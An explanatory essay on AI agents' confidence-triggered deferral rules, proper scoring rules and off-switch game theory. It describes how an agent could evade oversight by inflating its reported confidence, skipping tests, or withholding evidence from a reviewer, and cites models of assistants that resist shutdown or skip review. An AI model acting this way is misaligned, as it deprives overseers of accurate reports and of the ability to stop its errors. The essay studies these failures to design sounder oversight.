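# Whether AI agents could game rules that stop them, or call in a human, when their confidence is low

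## How a rule triggered by low confidence works, and three ways it could be defeated

An AI agent is a system, now usually a large language model with access to software tools, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents edit code, answer customers and screen loan applications. Some of their mistakes are expensive, but paying a person to check every action would cost about as much as the agent saves. Many designs therefore use a deferral rule, under which the agent acts alone when its confidence is high and stops or calls in a human when its confidence is low. The overseer is whoever sets the rule and bears the consequences of the agent's errors. The reviewer is the person, or sometimes another system, who decides the cases the agent hands over.

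The agent itself normally supplies the confidence figure, so an agent that knows the rule and does better when it isn't stopped may have both a reason and a way to get around it. Gaming here means changing a report, an observation or a reviewer's view because of what the rule would otherwise do. The subject is hard largely because honest error can look the same from outside.

### From an estimate to a decision

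The agent chooses an action, such as merging a software patch or refusing a refund, and estimates the probability that the action is right. Software lets the action go ahead if the probability is above a threshold, and stops it or sends it to the reviewer if the probability is below, along with whatever the agent passes on about the case. The number the software receives is the agent's confidence report, which may differ from the probability the agent would use if it were betting.

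DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two costs. A review costs some amount of the reviewer's time. A wrong action that goes ahead costs more than that, and a right action costs nothing. If the agent's chance of being right is p, then letting it act costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average, while a review costs the same whatever p is. Review is the cheaper choice when

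cost of review < (1 − p) × cost of an error,

which rearranges to p < 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error). The right-hand side is the optimal threshold. With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 5, it is 0.8. An agent with a 90% chance of being right costs the overseer 0.5 on average if it acts, so a review would waste money. At 70% the figure is 1.5, and a review is a bargain.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces the idea of declining low-confidence cases to a rule that Chow published in 1970. Under that rule, a classifier with a penalty of 0.2 for each case it declines should give a positive answer only when its confidence in that answer is above 0.8. The rule depends only on whether confidence is above the threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. An agent at 0.75 that wanted to proceed would therefore only need to overstate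 its confidence by six percentage points.

The derivation assumes fixed, known costs and a reviewer who is always right. It also doesn't specify whether confidence means the probability that a single step is right or that the whole task is. An agent that takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, clears a threshold of 0.8 at every step, but if the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. In practice, errors within a run tend to be linked. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) shows by counterexample that accurate confidence at each step does not guarantee accurate confidence about the whole run.

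A constant error in the agent's confidence estimate has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the estimate is always 0.1 too high, a threshold of 0.8 works as one of 0.7, and cases between 0.7 and 0.8 go ahead when they should have gone to review. At a true probability of 0.75, the expected loss from going ahead is 1.25, compared with 1 for a review. If the estimate is always 0.1 too low, cases between 0.8 and 0.9 go to review unnecessarily. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If cases are spread evenly across the range, doubling the bias quadruples the extra loss, because it doubles both the number of misrouted cases and the average extra loss from each.

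An overseer who has measured a constant bias of 0.1 can cancel it by raising the threshold to 0.9, but this may achieve nothing if the agent adjusts its reports to the threshold.

### Calibration, and how to pay for an honest number

An agent is calibrated if about 80% of the cases on which it reports 80% confidence turn out well, and the same match holds at other confidence levels.

A deferral rule needs more than a calibrated score. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that a score equal to the average success rate on every case is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which cases will fail. In their data, 81% of the answers were correct. A model that reported 0.81 every time would always clear a threshold of 0.8, and all its errors would go through. The score must also tend to be higher for successes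 than for failures. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success has a higher score than a randomly picked failure. The AUROC is 1 if every success scores higher than every failure, and 0.5 if the scores are no better than coin-flipping.

Overseers who want an agent to report the probability it believes can use a proper scoring rule, a tool from statistics. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the forecast she believes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The best-known example for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

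Suppose an agent believes that its chance of success is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 after a success and 0.7² = 0.49 after a failure, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The average rises to 0.25 if it reports 0.9 and to 0.22 if it reports 0.6. For an agent that believes p and reports q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when the agent reports what it believes. Other reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same agent would average 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do best to exaggerate.

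Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits Brier with showing in 1950 that forecasters cannot game the squared penalty. That result holds as long as the forecast affects only the score, but under a deferral rule the agent's reported confidence also determines whether it may act.

### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

The best-supported motive comes from training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models confidently state falsehoods partly because the usual tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks that are scored this way, including SWE-bench, a collection of real software repair jobs. Similarly, training that rewards finished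 tasks and gives nothing for tasks handed to a human would teach an agent to keep going instead of asking for help. The agent would learn this habit even if it had never heard of a deferral rule. The habit becomes a motive for gaming once the agent can tell what the rule would do and how to change the result.

Financial incentives could also discourage referrals to a human. A firm that charges per completed task, or tracks how long customers stay engaged, loses a little with each referral, and its choice of training targets could pass its preference for fewer referrals on to the agent. An agent might also pursue a goal that being stopped would frustrate. The off-switch game, in which an AI system either acts at once or leaves a person free to switch it off, is a formal study of that situation. Both are arguments from incentives, not observations of deployed agents.

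### Three routes round the rule

Picture an agent about to put a patch live in a payment system, under a threshold of 0.8 and the costs used earlier.

The most obvious way for an agent to defeat the rule is to misreport its confidence. Suppose it puts its chance of success at 0.7 but reports 0.85, and the higher figure gets it permission to proceed when it would otherwise have been stopped. If the agent is rewarded only by a Brier score, the lie worsens that score by 0.15², or about 0.02, on average. The approval prize is whatever the agent gains from permission, beyond its score for accuracy. If the prize is worth more than 0.02, the agent gains by lying. One later experiment tests for this kind of inflation by rewarding a language model for being trusted.

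An agent can also report its confidence honestly but avoid evidence that might lower it, which economists call strategic ignorance. Suppose its confidence in the patch is 0.82 and it has not yet run the full set of tests. There is an 80% chance that the tests pass, which would raise its confidence to 0.95, and a 20% chance that they fail, which would cut it to 0.30. If it skips the tests, it reports 0.82 and is certain to go ahead. If it runs them, it has a 20% chance of being stopped. The overseer would be better off if the agent ran the tests, because the expected loss is 0.9 without them and 0.4 with them, not counting any loss from running them. The report would not reveal the problem, because 0.82 is calibrated given what the agent knew.

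An agent can also defeat the rule by influencing the reviewer, after the rule has worked as designed and sent the case to a person. That person reads a summary the agent wrote and files the agent chose to attach. Every line of the summary can be accurate while it omits the one log entry that would have changed the decision. The threshold formula assumes that review catches every error. If the agent can sway the reviewer, fewer errors are caught and the case for review weakens. At these costs, a reviewer who catches half of the agent's errors and never blocks a good action is worth calling only when the agent's confidence is below 0.6, and one who catches a fifth of them is never worth calling.

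### How good confidence reports are when nothing rides on them

Agents' confidence reports are often wrong even when the agents have no incentive to misreport, and the errors are mostly overestimates, which gaming the rule would also produce. Anyone looking for gaming therefore first needs to measure how far the reports are off without an incentive.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured AI agents' confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks that require, on average, changes to about 107 lines across four files. Three models, since superseded, attempted the tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, the copy could read the code but not run or change anything. During the work, it was given the steps taken so far, and afterwards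 it was given the finished patch. In one variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number. No permission or reward depended on the estimate.

| Average estimate of success (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After finishing | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After finishing, told to find bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
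| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |

The averages are bad, but for a deferral rule it matters more whether the estimates rank good patches above bad ones. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, so they barely separated the two. Estimates made beforehand, with less information, did slightly better for all three models, though the difference could be due to chance. Confidence usually fell during the work, by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failing tasks were 0.7 or higher.

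A statistical correction can fix the averages but cannot improve the ranking. For GPT, Kaddour and colleagues found that one such correction reduced calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But with a success rate of 35% and scores that barely distinguish one task from another, corrected confidence reports would seldom reach 0.8, and the rule would send nearly everything to a human.

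The study is small and covers only coding. Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks, and the intervals around the AUROC figures are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's estimates before starting). Later work also finds that models overestimate their success, by widely varying amounts. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on command-line tasks, and the overestimates ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Lin and colleagues followed four models over runs of up to 50 steps and found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

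Alves and Vermeersch tested confidence directly as a gate in question answering, an easier setting, using 10,705 answers from one small model with two billion parameters. The model's stated confidence took only eight distinct values and ranked correct answers above wrong ones little better than chance. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate passed almost every answer, and 82% of those it passed were correct, compared with 80% of all answers. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of about 0.88. At the same threshold, 95% of the answers it passed were correct, and it passed 76% of all the correct ones. The model's internal state therefore held a good deal of information that its stated confidence did not reflect. About 98% of the answers came from a single reading-comprehension benchmark, so the exact figures may not hold for other kinds of questions.

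Could these inflated numbers be gaming after all, left over from training that rewarded confidence? *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to saying so: it puts the overconfidence down to an agent's incentive to justify an action it has already committed to. (It also found the scores useful for ranking cases, which is more than the SWE-bench Pro results would suggest.)

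Other evidence suggests that models overstate their confidence by mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, and chose the contracts so that the model could solve about half. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then decided for itself whether to accept, so it gained nothing by overstating that chance. The models still overstated their chances, and their decisions were roughly what a rational agent would choose if it believed the stated figures. This reduced some models' profits. A model that knew its real chances would presumably have declined more of the contracts. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning for this experiment, so the result may not apply to models that deliberate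 at length.

The errors also go in both directions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred what eight models believed about their own accuracy from how often they escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini overrated itself by 27 points in one condition on toxic comments but underrated itself by 38 in one on loan approval. An agent trying to escape review would have no reason to underrate itself. The researchers also trained a model to work through the cost comparison explicitly, and it made almost perfect decisions as long as the prompt told it how accurate it was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it.

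Training can also make an agent's confidence scores more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent by scoring its confidence against the eventual result of each task cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but still had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

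A model can openly disregard a confidence threshold without trying to game it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. These models reacted to the wording and almost entirely ignored the threshold, so they could not game it. Larger models may be able to, since Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier test did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and above they would still have scored better by never answering.

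## An aligned assistant that sometimes skips the human's decision

The motives described so far set the agent against the overseer, because the agent gains from permission to act and the overseer bears the harm from its mistakes. Suppose instead that the agent is an assistant that wants only what the human wants. Researchers have proved that, under strict assumptions, such an assistant would accept every review. They have also proved that without those assumptions, it sometimes serves the human better by not asking. In most of their models, one human is both overseer and reviewer.

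### Why an unsure assistant waits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an assistant that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The assistant moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the assistant off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The assistant receives the same payoff as the human, but only the human knows U.

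Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 75% chance that U, the action's value, is +4 and a 25% chance that it is −8. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on average. If the assistant waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. The difference of 2 is the expected harm that the human prevents. In general, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting at once or of not acting, which is zero, and it is greater than both whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the human's choice, which reveals whether U is positive.

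An assistant that already knew U would gain nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and would do worse by waiting if the human sometimes made mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also find that an assistant that learns the human's tastes from her past choices will leave the off switch alone only if it is unsure what she wants.

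Waiting can be better than acting at once even if the human makes mistakes. If she judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting in the example is worth 3 − 5e, which beats acting at once as long as she errs in fewer than 40% of cases. Some people err too often to be given an off switch, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error. A designer might try to make an assistant defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, adding uncertainty eventually lowered the value the assistant produced, and more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

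The result assumes that the assistant has exactly the same goal as the human, that its beliefs about what she might want are sound, and that she knows everything relevant that it knows. It also assumes that asking her has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that her response is the assistant's only way to learn more. The assumption about her knowledge fails, for example, when an agent has just read a large codebase for someone who hasn't read it.

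### The file deletion example

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption but still assume a shared goal, a rational human and no penalty for asking the human. The human and the assistant each see part of the situation, and the researchers look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for the job that works on only one version: legacy code on 1.0, modern code on 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

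| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. With version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. Legacy code yields +3 or −1, and modern code yields 0 or +5, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. An assistant that ran everything without asking would average 1/2.

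The whole improvement comes from one of the four combinations, version 1.0 with legacy code. A human on version 1.0 refuses because the code might be the kind that crashes her computer, so she misses a gain of 3 when it is legacy code. On version 2.0, she would have approved the useless legacy code anyway, so asking her would not have prevented that loss.

A single confidence threshold could not produce this policy, because the assistant is 50% confident that the code will work whether it is legacy or modern. A threshold of 0.8 sends both kinds to the human, for a payoff of 1, and a threshold below 0.5 sends neither, for a payoff of 1/2. With the 0.8 threshold, the assistant could reach 7/4 only by overstating its confidence in legacy code, which would be gaming the rule for the human's benefit. An overseer who knew that a failure loses 1 with legacy code and 5 with modern code could avoid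 this by setting a lower threshold for legacy code.

### Who should decide

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its information is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing to what the human already knows about the situation. If the human's information is redundant to the assistant, the assistant never needs to defer. Both results hold even when neither side knows everything. The original off-switch game is a special case of the first result, in which the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't.

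Full communication has the same effect. If the file-deleting assistant could tell the human which kind of code it had, she could decide every case correctly. Always asking would then yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the best possible result.

It would be natural to conclude that an assistant should ask more often as the human learns more, or as the assistant itself learns less. Garber and colleagues disprove both ideas with counterexamples. In a variant of the file deletion game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

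| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking her. She refuses when the version is 1.0 or 1.1, which she can't tell apart, and agrees when it is 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running code A without asking and asking only about code B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

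The better-informed human refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 1.1, because code B produces the largest gains and losses on those versions. Those choices are wrong for code A, which is useful on 1.0 and harmful on 1.1, so the assistant doesn't ask her about code A. If it always had to ask, the payoff would be 7/6, which is higher than before she could see the full version number but lower than the best the pair could achieve.

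In the other counterexample, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. Its help is always useful to a novice. For an expert, it does harm when there are few bugs (−4) or some bugs (−1), and good when there are many (+2). An assistant that can count the bugs exactly asks before acting unless there are many, and the pair gets every case right, for a payoff of 11/6. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it has to treat them the same way. Acting without asking in both cases loses 1 when an expert has some bugs. Asking every time would lose 2 when an expert has many, because an expert who can't tell which case she is in would always refuse. The assistant therefore asks only when there are few bugs, and the payoff falls to 5/3.

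Limited communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues show that giving the assistant one extra message can take it from always asking to almost never asking. For example, an assistant might face three kinds of case and report to the human on a form with two boxes. If two of the kinds need opposite answers from the human, the assistant does best to give each its own box and handle the third kind without asking, because putting the third kind in either box would make that box ambiguous. With no boxes, the assistant may do best to refer every case and let the human approve only what is safe in all three. With three boxes, it can ask every time again. Restricting what the human can tell the assistant can also reduce deference.

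Part of the explanation is that a request for review also gives the human information. When the file-deleting assistant asks for review, the human can infer that the code is modern. But both counterexamples about information still hold when the human ignores what a request implies. In that case, better information can even lower the joint payoff, which could give a loyal assistant a reason to interfere with what the human sees.

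These proofs show only that such cases exist. Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice, and a trained model may not find the optimal policy.

### What an overseer can conclude from a skipped review

An overseer reading the file-deleting assistant's log would find that it ran code without permission in half of all cases and that half of those runs failed. A careless or self-interested agent could leave the same log, so neither the skipped reviews nor the failures show that an agent has bad goals. The overseer would learn more by comparing the unreviewed actions with what review would have achieved. The unreviewed legacy runs are worth +1 each on average, but they would have been worth −1/2 if the assistant had sent every case to the human.

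In this example, forcing the assistant to ask every time lowers the payoff by 0.75 per case, or about 43% of what is achievable. An overseer might reasonably accept that loss. As Garber and colleagues point out, the model's payoff may leave out things the human cares about, so a policy that maximises it may not be best for her. The overseer also seldom knows that an agent's goals match the human's, which the analysis so far has assumed.

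### When the assistant's goals are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when that assumption fails. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games, including the off-switch game, in which an assistant tries to serve a human whose goals it has to learn. In Carey's example, the assistant has a 10% chance of a programming error that flips a sign in its reward function, and there is an independent 50% chance that the flipped term matters. When both happen, which is 5% of the time, the assistant assigns a value of +54 to an action that is worth −50 to the human, and it takes that action whatever she tells it. Those cases reduce the expected value of the game by 2.5, and the human can never earn more than 2 in the others, so she loses on average no matter what she does.

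Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty assistant expects obeying it to lead to a lower reward. The original theorem requires the assistant to have correct beliefs about what the human wants, given the evidence. This assistant doesn't meet that requirement because, although it is unsure about the human's tastes, it is certain of the faulty formula that turns them into rewards. A rule that makes it defer when its confidence is low wouldn't catch the problem either, since it could honestly report high confidence in the harmful action.

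Carey finds that hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command restores a positive expected value of 0.9, but only if the assistant can't avoid the situations in which the command is available. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. A large reward makes properly working assistants shut down too, and a reward that exactly compensates the assistant leaves it indifferent, so it will avoid the switch for even a trivial gain. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward signal can satisfy five standard requirements for an agent that accepts correction in all the environments the paper considers. It instead ranks safety objectives strictly above the task reward, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh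 them.

Part of the guarantee survives when the differences in goals are smaller. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an assistant that repeatedly chooses between acting and asking while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If the two have identical rewards, any switch from asking to acting that benefits the assistant also benefits the human. If each also has a private reward of at most κ per step, such a switch can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.99, a private reward of just 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4. The approval prize described earlier is a private reward, so the guarantee weakens as the prize grows and as the agent gives later rewards more weight.

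Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the assistant and one standing in for the human, on 144 scenarios involving software tools. The models shared a reward that penalised both harm and unnecessary questions. They learned to coordinate review at the risky steps and mostly skip it elsewhere. This suggests that trained models can learn when to defer if they share a reward, though no real person took part.

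### When asking costs something

Review takes the human's time, and counting that time changes even the original off-switch result. In the opening example, waiting was better than acting by 2, so a loyal assistant should act alone if the time a question takes is worth more than that. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) illustrates this with a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. The robot would do nothing its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. With the values used in the previous section, an aligned and well-calibrated assistant would choose to ask whenever its confidence fell below 0.8 even without the rule, so the rule makes a difference only when the agent's goals are misaligned or its confidence is miscalibrated.

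Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that there is only one decision. In their example, a game lasts 100 rounds, and the assistant can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off. With 99 rounds left, the assistant serves her better by disobeying. It stays on, does nothing that round and then proposes the other action. If she could answer "wait" as well as "shut off", it would have no reason to disobey. Freedman and Gleave note that the assistants in their examples mostly fail by pausing or acting cautiously and seldom take the action the human rejected.

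A penalty for asking can do more damage when the human doesn't treat a question as a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way. Grabbing an item at speed would lose 840 on average, but would gain 430 if the shelf were sound. The operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot shares her goals and has detected the danger, but it predicts that she would say yes, so it grabs the item without asking to avoid the penalty.

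If both understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, she would take a request as a sign of a hazard and stop the grab. The robot, which isn't sure how much she minds accidents, should then ask whenever there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that she would want to stop it. Tong suggests making requests rare so that they carry information. A deferral rule that sends the operator many harmless cases would make requests less informative and teach her to approve them by habit.

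Gleave, commenting on the post with Freedman, prefers an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident, so they fall well short of that condition.

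## Paying for accurate confidence while using it to grant permission

An agent that benefits from approval can gain more by misreporting its confidence than it loses under a proper scoring rule. Researchers first studied this conflict in human experts. Their remedy works only if the decision-maker knows how much the expert stands to gain.

### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor planning a ceremony. She will hold it in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, when she will rent a banquet hall instead. She pays the local weather forecaster by a proper scoring rule, but he is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. When he thinks the chance of rain is just below the threshold, exaggerating it slightly barely lowers his expected payment from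 the mayor and earns him the kickback.

Boutilier's remedy is to deduct the forecaster's gain from his pay. If the kickback is $50, the mayor pays him the usual score, minus $50 whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so only the score is left and honesty is again his best policy. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal is a proper scoring rule minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the threshold beforehand, as long as he can check afterwards which decision the mayor made. If she keeps the threshold secret and makes no deduction, he has less reason to lie, but he will still distort his forecast when he has a fair idea of where the threshold is.

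The deduction may leave the forecaster expecting to lose money, in which case he would rather not forecast. To persuade him, the mayor could have to pay as much as the largest difference between his gains from any two decisions. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who share the decision-maker's interests, who have little at stake compared with her, or whom she can compel to forecast. An overseer can compel an AI agent to report its confidence, so the harder problem is finding out how much the agent gains from approval. If the mayor knows each of the forecaster's possible gains only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can still profit from lying, but by at most 2δ.

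### The approval model

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, but without the deduction. In its model, training has already fixed how the agent is rewarded, and the overseer controls only the rule that turns confidence reports into permission.

The agent knows the true probability p that its action will succeed. It reports a confidence r, and the overseer approves the action with probability q(r), under a rule announced in advance. With the Brier score, the agent chooses r to maximise

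approval prize × q(r) − accuracy weight × (r − p)².

The first term is what the agent expects to gain from approval, and the second is what it expects to lose in score by misreporting. The agent's choice depends only on the ratio of the prize to the accuracy weight. This prize ratio is the largest expected score penalty the agent would accept for guaranteed approval.

The overseer wants to approve an action whenever p is above a break-even probability, which equals

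(value of review − value of failure) / (value of success − value of failure).

With the penalties used earlier, 1 for a review and 5 for an error, the break-even confidence is again 0.8. Lovén and Tarkoma's main example has a break-even of 0.4, which would fit a task where success is worth 3, failure −2 and review 0. Its prize ratio is 0.09.

### Why no useful rule keeps the reports honest

Suppose the overseer approves each action with a probability equal to the agent's reported confidence. Overstating confidence by x raises the expected prize by 0.09x and lowers the expected reward for accuracy by x², so the agent does best by adding 0.045 to every report, except near the top of the scale. The overseer can subtract 0.045 to recover the agent's actual confidence. But this rule is bad at separating good actions from bad ones. It approves an action with a 20% chance of success about a quarter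 of the time, though the overseer would rather never approve it.

The overseer must approve everything above 0.4 and nothing below it to separate them perfectly. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule can do this. They also prove that if the agent reports honestly at every value of p, the rule must give every report the same chance of approval, so the reports have no effect on the decision.

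The reason is that small lies carry very small penalties. If an agent at p = 0.4 copied the report of an agent at p = 0.7, its penalty would be 0.3² = 0.09. That is exactly the value of certain approval, so if these were the only two agents, the overseer could reject the first and approve the second. But agents in between must be honest too. If the distance is divided into ten steps of 0.03, an agent can copy the report one step up for a penalty of 0.03² = 0.0009. The approval probability can therefore rise by at most 0.0009/0.09 = 0.01 per step, or 0.1 in total. With a hundred steps, the total can't exceed 0.01. As the steps get smaller, the permitted total rise shrinks to zero.

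Lovén and Tarkoma credit the core of this result to Boutilier and to research on decision markets. They add that the overseer causes the problem by choosing the best available rule for using the agent's reports. The agent will then report dishonestly, even if it is penalized for every inaccuracy.

### Setting the bar high enough to allow for exaggeration

The overseer can still make the right decisions by allowing for the exaggeration. An agent at break-even, with p = 0.4, would lose (r − 0.4)² by reporting r. That loss equals the prize of 0.09 when r is 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma call 0.7 the reserve report, and prove that approving every report at or above it approves exactly the actions the overseer wants.

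| True probability p | Penalty for reporting 0.7 | What the agent reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 | Stopped |
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.35 | Stopped |
| 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.70 | Approved |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.70 | Approved |
| 0.80 | none needed | 0.80 | Approved |

An agent whose true confidence is 0.45 gains 0.09 − 0.0625 = 0.0275 by inflating its report by 25 percentage points. At 0.35, the penalty for the same claim would exceed the value of approval, so the agent reports its true confidence and is stopped.

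An overseer who believed the reports would set the approval threshold at 0.4. The agent is willing to exaggerate by up to 0.3, so it would get approval for every action with p above 0.1. With the payoffs above and p spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect screening gains 0.9 per case over reviewing everything. The overseer's threshold gains 0.675, which is a quarter less. Approving everything without asking gains 0.5.

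The right bar depends on the score used. The formula for it, break-even plus the square root of the prize ratio, holds for the Brier score but not for scores in general. The bar doesn't depend on how common good and bad actions are, whereas the reserve price in a standard auction model depends on how much bidders are likely to value the item.

The reports are still wrong. If p is spread evenly, 30% of all reports are exactly 0.7, and only 55% of the actions with that report succeed. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this is harmless when the number only opens or closes a gate, but not when other people use it. It would mislead a clinician who read it as a triage score or an insurer who used it to set a premium. Averaging the forecasts of several agents wouldn't help if they all exaggerated in the same direction.

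The remedy also assumes that the agent knows p. If the agent is wrong about its chances, the bar sorts actions by the agent's mistaken belief. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.45 when it is really 0.2 will still claim 0.7 and pass. The coding agents tested on SWE-bench Pro could barely tell their good patches from their bad ones, so for them a perfectly chosen bar would remove the effect of the incentive but leave most of the errors.

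### If the overseer misjudges the prize

To choose the bar, the overseer must know the prize ratio, which depends on how the agent was trained. Nobody specifies this ratio when training a language model. An overseer could try to estimate it by giving the agent tasks with known success rates and finding the lowest rate at which it still claims to clear the bar. The prize may also vary from task to task, for example if the agent has more to gain from finishing an urgent job.

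With the bar at 0.7, the agent gets approval whenever p is at least 0.7 minus the square root of the true ratio. If the ratio is 0.16, the bar admits actions with p as low as 0.3. If it is 0.04, the bar stops good actions with p between 0.4 and 0.5. Either mistake loses only 0.025 per case in the example, about 3% of the gain from perfect screening, because the misjudged actions are close to break-even. The loss rises to 0.225 at a ratio of 0.36, where actions with a 10% chance of success get through. At a ratio of 0.49 or above, every action passes.

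Charging the agent for approval, as Boutilier proposed for human experts, would make it report its confidence honestly again. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the charge must exactly equal what the agent gains from approval. They also show that if raising the confidence threshold for approval already works, the charge would not improve the overseer's decisions, so it is then useful only when someone needs to know the agent's true confidence. An agent that has no money and whose reward was fixed during training also has no way to pay the charge.

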